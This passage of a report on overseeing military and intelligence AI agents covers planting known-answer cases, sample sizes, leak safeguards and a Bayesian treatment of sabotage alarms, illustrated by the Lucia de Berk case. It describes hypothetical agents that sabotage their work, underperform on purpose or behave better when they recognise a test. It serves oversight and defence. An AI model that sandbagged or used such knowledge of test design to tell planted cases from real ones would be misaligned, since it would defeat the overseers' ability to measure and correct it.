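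Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, looked more closely at 51 cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. They never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a correct yes-or-no answer (43 percent). The inconclusive rate was 31 percent when the items came from the same gun and 74 percent when they came from different guns. The paper's overall rate is 40.3 percent because its denominator is all 558 determinations, including those for items unfit for comparison.

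The centre had deliberately submitted some poor evidence, so "inconclusive" was often a reasonable answer. But a scoring rule that always accepts it can't show whether an examiner has become less willing to decide. An overseer of an AI agent should specify beforehand which planted cases deserve a definite answer, and report the share of non-answers next to the error rate.

Houston Forensic Science Center's *SIGNED Meeting Minutes Sept. 12 2025* (2025) reports that the programme submitted 4,078 cases in its first ten years and that staff spent roughly 5,000 hours making the evidence, or about an hour and a quarter per case. The programme also helped to confirm a problem unrelated to the analysts, a manufacturing defect in a supplier's product. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) records 350 blind cases in 2024. It also mentions a visit by the Colorado Bureau of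 Investigation, which wanted to learn about the programme after alleged data manipulation. So at least one other agency has considered blind cases in connection with deliberate wrongdoing as well as honest error.

### Adapting the method to an intelligence agent

No government agency appears to have said publicly that it planted cases with known answers in the live work of an AI system in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon's manual requires hidden test cases for formal tests, not for live work. The procedure below adapts the methods that airports and Houston use to test people.

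The overseer first needs to choose a task that has many similar cases with clear answers and a pause between the agent's output and anyone's use of it. Ranking reports meets these conditions, but blocking network addresses does not if the agent's blocks take effect before anyone can intervene.

A small team then builds cases from the archive. For the ranking agent, the team might take reports from four years ago that correctly warned of an attack, others that sounded alarming but proved false, and some routine ones. The false alarms keep an agent from scoring well by ranking every alarming report highly. The team has to update dates, names and places, and check that the changes haven't altered the right answer. It should plant whole reports instead of adding a sentence to a real one, for the same reason that complete pictures of bags work better than weapons added to pictures of real bags.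 As with replayed cases, it should avoid events whose outcome the model may already know.

People outside the work write the answer key. Two experienced analysts who neither use the agent nor work for its supplier could independently decide whether a competent ranking would put the report in the day's top forty. If they disagree, the team drops the case. The key can still be wrong, as Houston's contaminated cocaine shows, so someone should recheck it whenever the agent fails a case. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases it passed, since otherwise corrections can only raise its score.

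The seeding rate is the share of the workload that consists of planted cases. At 1 percent, the ranking agent would get two planted reports a day, or 60 a month. The earlier estimate was that only 78 of the 6,000 real reports in a month mattered, so if all 60 planted reports were important ones, they would make up 43 percent of the important reports the agent saw. If only 20 were, the share would be 20 percent. The share is much higher in airport screening, where almost every bomb an officer sees on the screen is a fake. The overseer should therefore set a rate for each kind of case as well as for the whole workload, and let a computer choose the times at random.

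Software then removes the planted reports from each day's ranking before the analysts see it. If both were in the top forty, the real reports ranked 41st and 42nd move up, so the analysts still read forty real reports. The overseer scores the agent's original ranking.

### Keeping a planted case from causing harm

On a Wednesday in April 2006, an officer at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive on the X-ray screen. The officer pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but the machine did not respond, according to AviationPros' *glitch caused atlanta airport shutdown*. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the words "This is a test" would normally have appeared after a short delay. Staff followed procedure and searched the bags by hand, but found nothing, because the image was a test. Officials closed the checkpoints for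 two hours. No planes left for more than an hour, and arrivals were at least 90 minutes late.

The staff in Atlanta did nothing wrong. The system depended on one signal to distinguish a fake bomb from a real one, and that signal failed. In a military system, the same failure could lead a commander to fire first on a false report of an incoming attack, or it could put a false target on a real strike list and kill the people the check was meant to protect. The unit has to design the safeguards before it writes any test cases, and it should not plant them at all if it can't hold the agent's output without delaying real warnings.

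Houston takes care to keep its fake cases out of shared records. The fingerprint tests use invented identities in a local database, and the laboratory doesn't search state or national databases for them. An internal database holds staff DNA so analysts can recognise a planted profile before it enters the national one. Test bullets and cartridge cases bypass the national ballistics network. The centre also tells the police officer named on a fake request about the test, in case an analyst calls with a question.

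A military unit needs similar barriers. It should give planted cases only to the agent, through the agent's own copy of the incoming data, and never put them in a database that other units use. It should not plant anything in a system that can pass a target to a weapon without a person's approval. A duty officer should hold a separate list of planted cases, so that people can identify a fake with one phone call if the software fails. The unit should rehearse its response to a leaked case, and stop planting in a crisis, when people have less time to check. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, someone has to remove the planted reports from them, or a false warning could influence a later judgment about a real case.

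Staff who know about the planted cases might also dismiss a real warning as a test. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where officers may assume that a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no fake threat. The unit's rule should be that staff treat everything that reaches them as real unless the duty officer says otherwise.

Some of these precautions make planted cases less realistic. A planted target with coordinates in an empty test range is safer than one in a city, but it is less like the targets the agent usually sees. Safety has to come first when it conflicts with realism, and this limits which tasks the method can test.

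### How many planted cases are enough

The overseer can score planted cases as soon as the agent responds, because the answer is known beforehand. It can also score all of them, whereas only 40 percent of the hypothetical unit's real judgments ever receive a score. Planting cases also removes most confounders, since the team controls how difficult the cases are, no enemy can change the outcome, and no analyst has edited the answer. Luck still affects the scores, so the overseer needs as many planted cases as it would real outcomes.

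| What the overseer wants to show | Cases by formula | Cases by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A fall from 80 to 75 percent | 418 | About 430 |
| A fall from 98 to 93 percent | 79 | 95, with the alarm at five errors |
| A failure rate no higher than 5 percent | 60 | 59, with no failures |
| A failure rate no higher than 1 percent | 300 | 299, with no failures |

The first two rows assume a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, as before. The formula and the exact calculation differ most in the second row because errors come in whole numbers. With 79 cases, an alarm set at four errors would have a 7.4 percent false-alarm rate, while one set at five would catch the drop only 66 percent of the time. The unit needs 95 cases to meet both standards.

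Cases that a willing agent almost always gets right are therefore very efficient for detecting a drop. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace images that officers find too easily, but airports want to compare officers with one another, which they can't do if everyone scores 95 percent. An overseer who compares one agent with its own baseline benefits from a baseline near 100 percent. However, easy cases can't reveal a drop confined to hard ones, so the unit should plant both kinds and score them separately.

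The last two rows use the earlier rule of 3 divided by n, which gives 95 percent confidence. Calculated exactly, an agent that fails 5 percent of cases has a 4.8 percent chance of getting through 59 without a failure (0.95 to the power of 59). For a 1 percent failure rate, the chance falls below 5 percent at 299 cases. These standards are demanding for an honest agent. One that is right 98 percent of the time is well within the 5 percent limit, but it has only a 30 percent chance of getting through 59 cases without an error. If the overseer decides in advance to allow one failure, the required numbers of cases rise to 93 and 473.

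Whether a unit can plant enough cases depends on its workload. At two a day, the ranking agent would complete 418 in seven months and 95 in less than seven weeks. The unit that drafts 600 judgments a year would plant only 30 a year at Houston's rate of 5 percent. It would need just over three years to plant the 95 easy cases and 14 years to plant 418, so it would detect a five-point drop far sooner by waiting for real outcomes.

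An AI agent can handle many more planted cases than a laboratory analyst, because the extra computing costs little. The time needed to write the cases limits how many can be planted. At an hour and a quarter each, 418 cases would take more than 500 hours, and a convincing intelligence report probably takes longer to prepare than a blood sample. The team might save time by writing ten versions of each old report, but results from versions of the same report would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the unit would need about 1,170 cases instead of 418.

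### Whether the agent treats planted and real cases alike

All of these numbers come from planted cases, so they apply to the agent's live work only if it treats planted and live cases alike. An agent that recognises a planted case may work harder on it, as some models do when they notice they are being tested. A perfect score would then be weak evidence of how it handles the other 99 percent of its work.

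A poor score is more informative than a good one. Suppose a copy of the agent gets 98 percent of the test cases right in an exercise, but the live agent gets 85 percent of the same cases right. Something has changed, whether or not the live agent recognised the cases as tests, and the overseer still has to find out what.

Old material can differ from current material because the world has changed. Armies replace equipment and rename units, agencies change how they write reports, and the subjects that matter this year may hardly appear in the archive. An editor who updates an old report may also miss some outdated details. The team can't remove every difference, but it can measure how noticeable the remaining ones are.

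The overseer can test whether planted reports pass as real by giving independent judges a mixture of 50 planted and 50 real reports to sort. A judge who guesses will get about 50 right, and will get 59 or more right less than 5 percent of the time. If a judge gets 70 right, the planted reports are too easy to recognise, and the team can use the judge's reasons to work out what to fix. Smaller differences take more reports to detect. A judge whose true accuracy is 60 percent has only a 62 percent chance of getting at least 59 out of 100 right, and the overseer would need about 155 reports to raise the chance of detection to 80 percent.

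A low seeding rate offers some protection. Suppose a judge recognises 60 percent of planted reports but also mistakes 40 percent of real ones for planted. If only 1 percent of reports are planted, one in 67 of the reports the judge flags will be planted.

At least one judge should be a capable AI model from another supplier, since it may notice patterns that people overlook. Several judges should rate each report, as in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues. The officers in that study agreed well on whether a weapon was in an impossible position, but hardly at all on whether it looked distorted, so a single officer's opinion on distortion would have been unreliable.

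The ratings can also make the score more accurate. If the agent gets 98 percent right on the reports that most judges recognised as planted and 88 percent right on the rest, the 88 percent figure is the better guide to its live work, provided the two groups are equally difficult. But even if no judge beats chance, the agent may be able to tell planted reports from real ones, because it may know things about its working environment that the judges do not.

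Another check repeats the idea of the 1977 study. The overseer gives the live agent 200 planted cases without saying that they are a test, then gives a separate copy the same cases in the same surroundings and tells it that they are. Suppose the copy gets 190 right and the live agent gets 176 right. They differ on 22 cases, and the copy is right on 18 of those. If the announcement made no difference, the copy would be right on at least 18 of the 22 by chance about once in 460 times. This would show that the agent does better when it knows it is in a test. It would not prove sabotage, because people also try harder during inspections, but it would mean that exercise scores overstate the agent's ordinary work.

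### The gravest decisions

The decisions an overseer most wants to check are the hardest to imitate. An archive may hold thousands of routine reports but only a few true warnings of war, and any model trained on history books will already have seen the best-known ones, such as the warnings before October 1973. Real preparations for war also leave traces in hundreds of reports from many sources over several weeks. The team would have to invent these reports, keep them consistent with one another and with real events at the time, and feed them to a live warning system, where a leak would be most dangerous.

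Houston has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It limits its blind fingerprint tests to burglaries, car thefts and other non-violent crimes, because its procedures would send prints from a violent crime to the state and national databases. Its examiners therefore never receive a fingerprint test disguised as a murder case. Firearms evidence often comes from serious crimes, but it takes a lot of work to imitate, and the firearms section completed only 51 blind cases in five and a half years.

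A unit can still plant test cases for parts of a grave decision. For example, it could plant a single report of fuel trucks moving towards a border and check whether a warning agent passes it on, with the output held as usual. If the agent passes on 59 such reports out of 59, the overseer knows that it rarely drops that kind of report on an ordinary day. The unit would need an exercise to test whether the agent would put forty of them together and conclude that an attack was coming.

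## Combining the evidence and deciding when to act

An overseer who scores real judgments, runs exercises and plants test cases may get an alarm from any of these methods. How seriously to take it depends on how common sabotage is. Suppose one agent in 1,000 sabotages its work, and a test has the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 agents, the test catches 80 of the 100 saboteurs and raises 4,995 false alarms among the 99,900 honest agents. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or about 1.6 percent, are real.

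Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The overseer multiplies the odds of sabotage before the alarm by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a saboteur is to trigger the alarm than an honest agent. Here the ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 16:999.

Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a guide to investigating medical staff suspected of murder, warn against the prosecutor's fallacy, a common mistake in court. An example is concluding that a suspect has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent because a cluster of deaths had a one-in-a-million chance of arising by coincidence. An overseer would make the same mistake by treating a 5 percent false-alarm rate as a 95 percent chance of sabotage.

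The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, because there are no confirmed cases from which to estimate it. A single alarm would raise the chance of sabotage to 14 percent if the true figure were 1 in 100, but to only 0.16 percent if it were 1 in 10,000. It also makes more sense to apply the figure to models than to copies, since a thousand copies of one model might all be saboteurs or all be honest.

### Why three alarms rarely count as three

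A second independent alarm would raise the chance of sabotage from 1.6 to about 20 percent, and a third to about 80 percent. Alarms are independent in this sense if an honest agent that has set off one is no more likely than any other honest agent to set off the next.

An exercise, a review of past judgments and a set of planted cases are seldom independent of one another. A small unit will probably take the exercise and the planted cases from the same archive, and ask the same two analysts to write the answers and score the real work. If those analysts are wrong about which reports matter, an honest agent will fail all three tests.

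*On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) gives the correct rule, which is to ask how probable each new piece of evidence is given the evidence already counted. Suppose an honest agent that has failed one test has a 60 percent chance of failing the second, and then an 80 percent chance of failing the third, while the chances for a saboteur are 90 and 95 percent. The second failure then multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.5, and the third by about 1.2. Together, the three failures raise the chance of sabotage to just under 3 percent rather than 80 percent.

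Suspicion can also make pieces of evidence depend on each other. Green and colleagues imagine a hospital where deaths double from 100 to 200 a year, for reasons unrelated to a nurse who has just arrived. Unbiased experts would call 10 percent of the deaths suspicious in both years, giving 10 and then 20. If the experts know about the nurse, they might call 5 percent suspicious before the nurse arrived and 15 percent afterwards, giving 5 and then 30, a sixfold rise instead of a twofold one. To avoid this, the overseer should hide from reviewers which agent is under suspicion and which cases it handled. The overseer should also use different people and different cases for each test, or treat the results as little more than one alarm.

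### How a run of coincidences convicted Lucia de Berk

On September 4, 2001, a baby died at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. That morning a nurse told a superior that a colleague, Lucia de Berk, had been on shift for too many resuscitations for it to be a coincidence. By 4 p.m. the hospital had contacted the police, according to *Lucia's TIME LINE*, a chronology by campaigners for de Berk.

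The hospital then listed the deaths and resuscitations of the previous two years that had aroused suspicion, and de Berk had been present at all of them. A retired professor of paediatrics advised that each death could be explained on its own but that together they were suspicious. This is the reverse of the CIA's mistake in the Ames case, where an official explained away the losses one at a time. Looking at cases together is better, but only if somebody has collected them fairly.

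An official review by Grimbergen, Groenhuijsen and Vogelzang, *Report of the triumvirate in the case against Mrs. de B* (2007), found that the police had settled on a suspect too soon and had searched only de Berk's main ward and her time there. Seven children died on that ward in the three years before 1999 and six from 1999 to 2001, one of them before de Berk arrived, so deaths had not risen. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classed incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been there, so the match between incidents and her shifts was partly circular.

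Henk Elffers, a law psychologist whom the court consulted as a statistician, calculated how likely that match was. De Berk had worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts at the Juliana, and all eight incidents there had occurred during her shifts. On two wards at another hospital, six of 19 incidents had occurred during her shifts. Elffers calculated a probability for each of the three wards and multiplied them to get 1 in 342 million.

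The multiplication was a mistake. Suppose a nurse works on ten wards and has an ordinary record on each, one that half of all nurses would equal or exceed. Multiplying ten halves gives 1 in 1,024, so this average nurse would look suspicious just for having worked in many places. Elffers also used the Juliana figures to test a suspicion that those same figures had raised. Meester and colleagues, two of whom were experts for the defence, used only the other hospital's figures and got a probability of 0.022, or about 1 in 45.

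Elffers had also assumed that every innocent nurse has the same chance of an incident on every shift. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, combined the three wards and got 1 in 3.8 million on that assumption. When they let the rate vary between nurses, the figure became 1 in 49, which shows how much the result depended on an unchecked assumption. They call this variation modest, but it implies that in two-thirds of pairs one nurse has at least twice the other's rate. Nobody had measured whether that is true, so 1 in 49 isn't the right answer either. The result was also sensitive to errors in the data. For the Juliana alone, Elffers's method gives 1 in 9 million, but if staff had forgotten six incidents in the other nurses' 887 shifts, it would give about 1 in 6,300.

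In March 2003 a court sentenced de Berk to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts. It said it had not relied on statistics, but Gill and colleagues explain that it needed convincing proof of only one or two murders. It could then treat the rest as proven because so many incidents in one nurse's shifts seemed very improbable. The medical evidence included digoxin, a heart drug, in the baby's blood. A Canadian toxicologist later told the official review that it was "quite shocking" to call this evidence of poisoning, since digoxin levels rise after death and the baby's level in life had probably been normal.

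The philosopher Ton Derksen and his sister Metta de Noo, a doctor, were the first to contest the court's reasoning, and Derksen's book led to the official review. De Berk left prison in April 2008, after more than six years, and the Supreme Court reopened the case that October. In April 2010 an appeal court acquitted her, ruling that there was no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases, according to RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010).

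Even a careful use of Bayes' rule could have misled the court. The econometrician Aart de Vos, who thought the evidence too weak to convict, started with a 1 in 100,000 chance of guilt and multiplied the odds by 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients, 5 for a diary entry about a "compulsion", and one-half because de Berk had never confessed. This gave a 90 percent chance of guilt, which falls to 15 percent without the toxicology. The calculation treated the four items as independent, although suspicion about the shifts had influenced how people interpreted the rest.

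### Telling sabotage from an ordinary fault

The calculations so far allow for only two kinds of agent, saboteurs and honest agents that work as well as they should. Many honest agents get worse because their data are old or their task has changed, and their results decline in the same way as a saboteur's. Suppose that of 1,000 agents, one is a saboteur, 100 have an ordinary fault and 899 are sound. The saboteur and the faulty agents each have an 80 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

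| Independent alarms | Chance that something is wrong | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Two | 97 percent | 1 percent |
| Three | More than 99 percent | 1 percent |

More alarms of this kind would never raise the chance of sabotage above 1 in 101, because a faulty agent is as likely as a saboteur to set off each one. The earlier figure of 80 percent came from leaving out ordinary faults. Hospitals have made this mistake too. Green and colleagues describe an English ward for newborns where a rise in deaths aroused suspicion until a statistician worked out when it had begun and a doctor recognised the date as the day the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. Graves likewise expects most anomalies in AI agents' behaviour to have innocent explanations.

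To tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, an overseer needs evidence that a fault would seldom produce. In the case of Harold Shipman, whose patients' death rates were discussed earlier, the police found false entries in medical records and altered wills that left patients' money to him. A forged will has fewer possible causes than a high death rate.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a drop in performance that affects only certain aims or benefits only certain parties. Suppose the ranking agent misses important reports about one country but handles equally difficult reports about its neighbours well. If 40 percent of saboteurs would show such a pattern but only 1 percent of agents with ordinary faults would, seeing the pattern raises the chance of sabotage from 1 to about 29 percent. An agent that assesses bids for spare parts would be similarly suspicious if it undervalued only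 the rivals of one company.

If an agent's ability returns when conditions change, that is also evidence of sabotage. The overseer could take the reports that the agent ranked too low, swap the names of the two countries, change nothing else and give the reports to a stored copy of the agent. If the copy ranks them correctly, the agent was able to do the work. Suppose 60 percent of saboteurs would recover in this way but only 3 percent of agents with ordinary faults. Multiplying the odds again, this time by 20, would raise the chance of sabotage to 89 percent.

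That figure is too high, because these two findings aren't independent either. An honest agent that had picked up a prejudice about one country from its training data would do badly only on that country and would recover when the names changed. If 30 percent of honest agents with the first pattern would also show the second, the chance of sabotage is about 44 percent. All of these percentages are guesses, but choosing them makes the overseer estimate how often an honest agent would produce the same evidence. The overseer needs to make the same estimate for any test of intent, such as comparing errors on routine and high-stakes cases.

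### Responses that do not require proof of intent

The table above also has a more encouraging implication. After two independent alarms, the overseer still has almost no idea whether the cause is sabotage, but can be 97 percent sure that something is wrong. That is enough to justify doing something about the agent's work.

An overseer can act on a weak alarm if the response causes little disruption, but needs stronger evidence for a more disruptive one. Suppose that restricting an agent wastes 10 hours of staff time a week if the agent is sound, and that failing to restrict a faulty one does harm worth 90 hours. Restricting the agent is then worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10 percent.

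No armed force or intelligence agency appears to have published thresholds of this kind for AI agents. The ones below are examples for the hypothetical unit that drafts 600 judgments a year.

| Response | Example of a threshold | Cost if the agent is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Score more cases | The running chart of errors reaches 25, or the planted cases raise an alarm | Some hours of analysts' time |
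| Give a second model the same cases | A fresh set of cases also shows a drop | Twice the computing, and time to reconcile answers |
| Narrow the agent's authority | The second model does better on some kind of case, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 100 times | Slower work on those cases |
| Withdraw the agent | It does more harm than its replacement would, even with narrower authority | Lost speed, and the replacement's own errors |
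| Reopen judgments the agent shaped | The unit has narrowed its authority or withdrawn it | Analysts' time, and doubt about sound judgments |

Even if the second model does better only because it is more capable, that is a good reason to give it the work. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two developers, which makes an independent check possible and gives a unit another model to switch to. When reopening judgments, the unit should use the logs to find those that affect decisions still in force and start with them. If an error could kill people within hours, the unit should go straight to requiring a person's approval after the first alarm.

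The unit should set these thresholds before the agent starts work, when nobody has a result to defend. Otherwise the supplier will find reasons to dismiss an alarm, and commanders may withdraw a good system after a disaster. Fixing the thresholds in advance also keeps people from treating a screening result as a final judgment. According to Grimbergen and colleagues, Elffers's calculation began as guidance for the police and became evidence in court without anyone formally deciding that it should.

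Withdrawing an agent after a single alarm would be very wasteful. In the example with 1,000 agents, an armed force that did so would lose about 45 sound agents and 80 with ordinary faults, and would catch the one saboteur only four times in five. If it scored more cases first, it would have about 126 reviews to carry out, which is manageable.

Withdrawal can also increase the number of errors. Suppose the unit's agent is still right on 80 percent of its 540 routine judgments a year but on only 50 percent of the 60 about possible attacks. Analysts working without it would get 65 percent of both right. Moving only the judgments about attacks to the analysts would prevent nine errors a year, but moving the routine ones as well would add 81. The unit might still withdraw the agent from both if it had strong evidence of sabotage, since an agent that deliberately fails at one kind of work may start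 to fail at others. Withdrawal could do more harm in wartime. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes AI as "now at the heart of American warfighting". A command that depends on an AI system may no longer have enough trained staff to replace it at short notice.

### Whether to adopt agents before their results can be checked

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment. Its two main reasons are that military AI is a race, so delay helps adversaries, and that armed forces learn by using systems, "gathering feedback within days not years" and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The strategy therefore lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Emil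 Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In September the department's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

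Graves argues that trust, rather than pace, limits adoption. A developer can patch a faulty model but can't recall an intelligence estimate that the model has already shaped. Graves therefore wants agencies to know what an agent can see, what it can change and what it tends to suppress before they trust it, and to vet it again periodically, as they do with cleared staff. CNAS calls the department's urgency appropriate, but notes that agencies now limit what their systems may do. For example, planning systems can't carry out their own plans, and cyber systems run in isolated environments under human oversight. CNAS expects growing pressure to relax these limits as models improve, and thinks that relaxing them would bring large advantages if there were confidence in the models' alignment. A natural conclusion from both arguments is that an agent's authority should depend on whether anyone can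 check its results, though neither Graves nor CNAS says so outright.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether using an agent will reveal a fault before the fault does serious harm, and the answer differs by task. The department's argument about learning is convincing for spare parts and deliveries, where results arrive within weeks. It is weak for warnings of war, because faster adoption produces more judgments that nobody can score and very little feedback. The argument about the race applies to every task, but an armed force can adopt an agent quickly without letting it decide alone. For example, an agent whose warnings nobody can score could advise analysts who also read the reports it ranked low. Their review would take time, which a few tasks, such as intercepting missiles, don't allow. For those tasks, the force has to rely on tests done beforehand.

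### Which proxy suits which task

The table shows the most useful substitute for real results in each kind of task. The times are rough estimates and assume the test cases already exist. Collecting enough cases for a statistical test takes longer.

| Task | Most suitable proxy | Time to an answer | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Workshop inspection of the parts the agent had replaced, and of a random sample it passed as sound | Days to months | How long a part replaced early would have lasted |
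| Logistics | Delivery records; wargames for wartime stocks | Days to weeks | Whether the stocks would last in a real war |
| Ranking reports | Planted reports, and a random sample of unread ones | Same day for planted reports; days for the sample | Reports whose importance emerges years later |
| Drafting assessments | An analyst's independent search of the same sources | Days | Whether the conclusion is true |
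| Cyber defence | Staged intrusions, and random checks of computers the agent passed as clean | Hours to days | Intruders that the human checkers also miss |
| Cyber attack | Trials on a copy of the target network | Hours to days | Backups and repairs the adversary has kept secret |
| Strike targeting | A second model and an analyst on the same target file; trials on a range | Hours to weeks | Who was in a building that no investigator reaches |
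| Warning of attack | Exercises with invented reports; planted single reports where the unit can hold the output safely | Same day to weeks | Whether the agent would recognise real preparations for war |
| Strategic forecasts | Extra questions with near deadlines | Weeks to months | Accuracy over several years, and possibilities the agent never raised |
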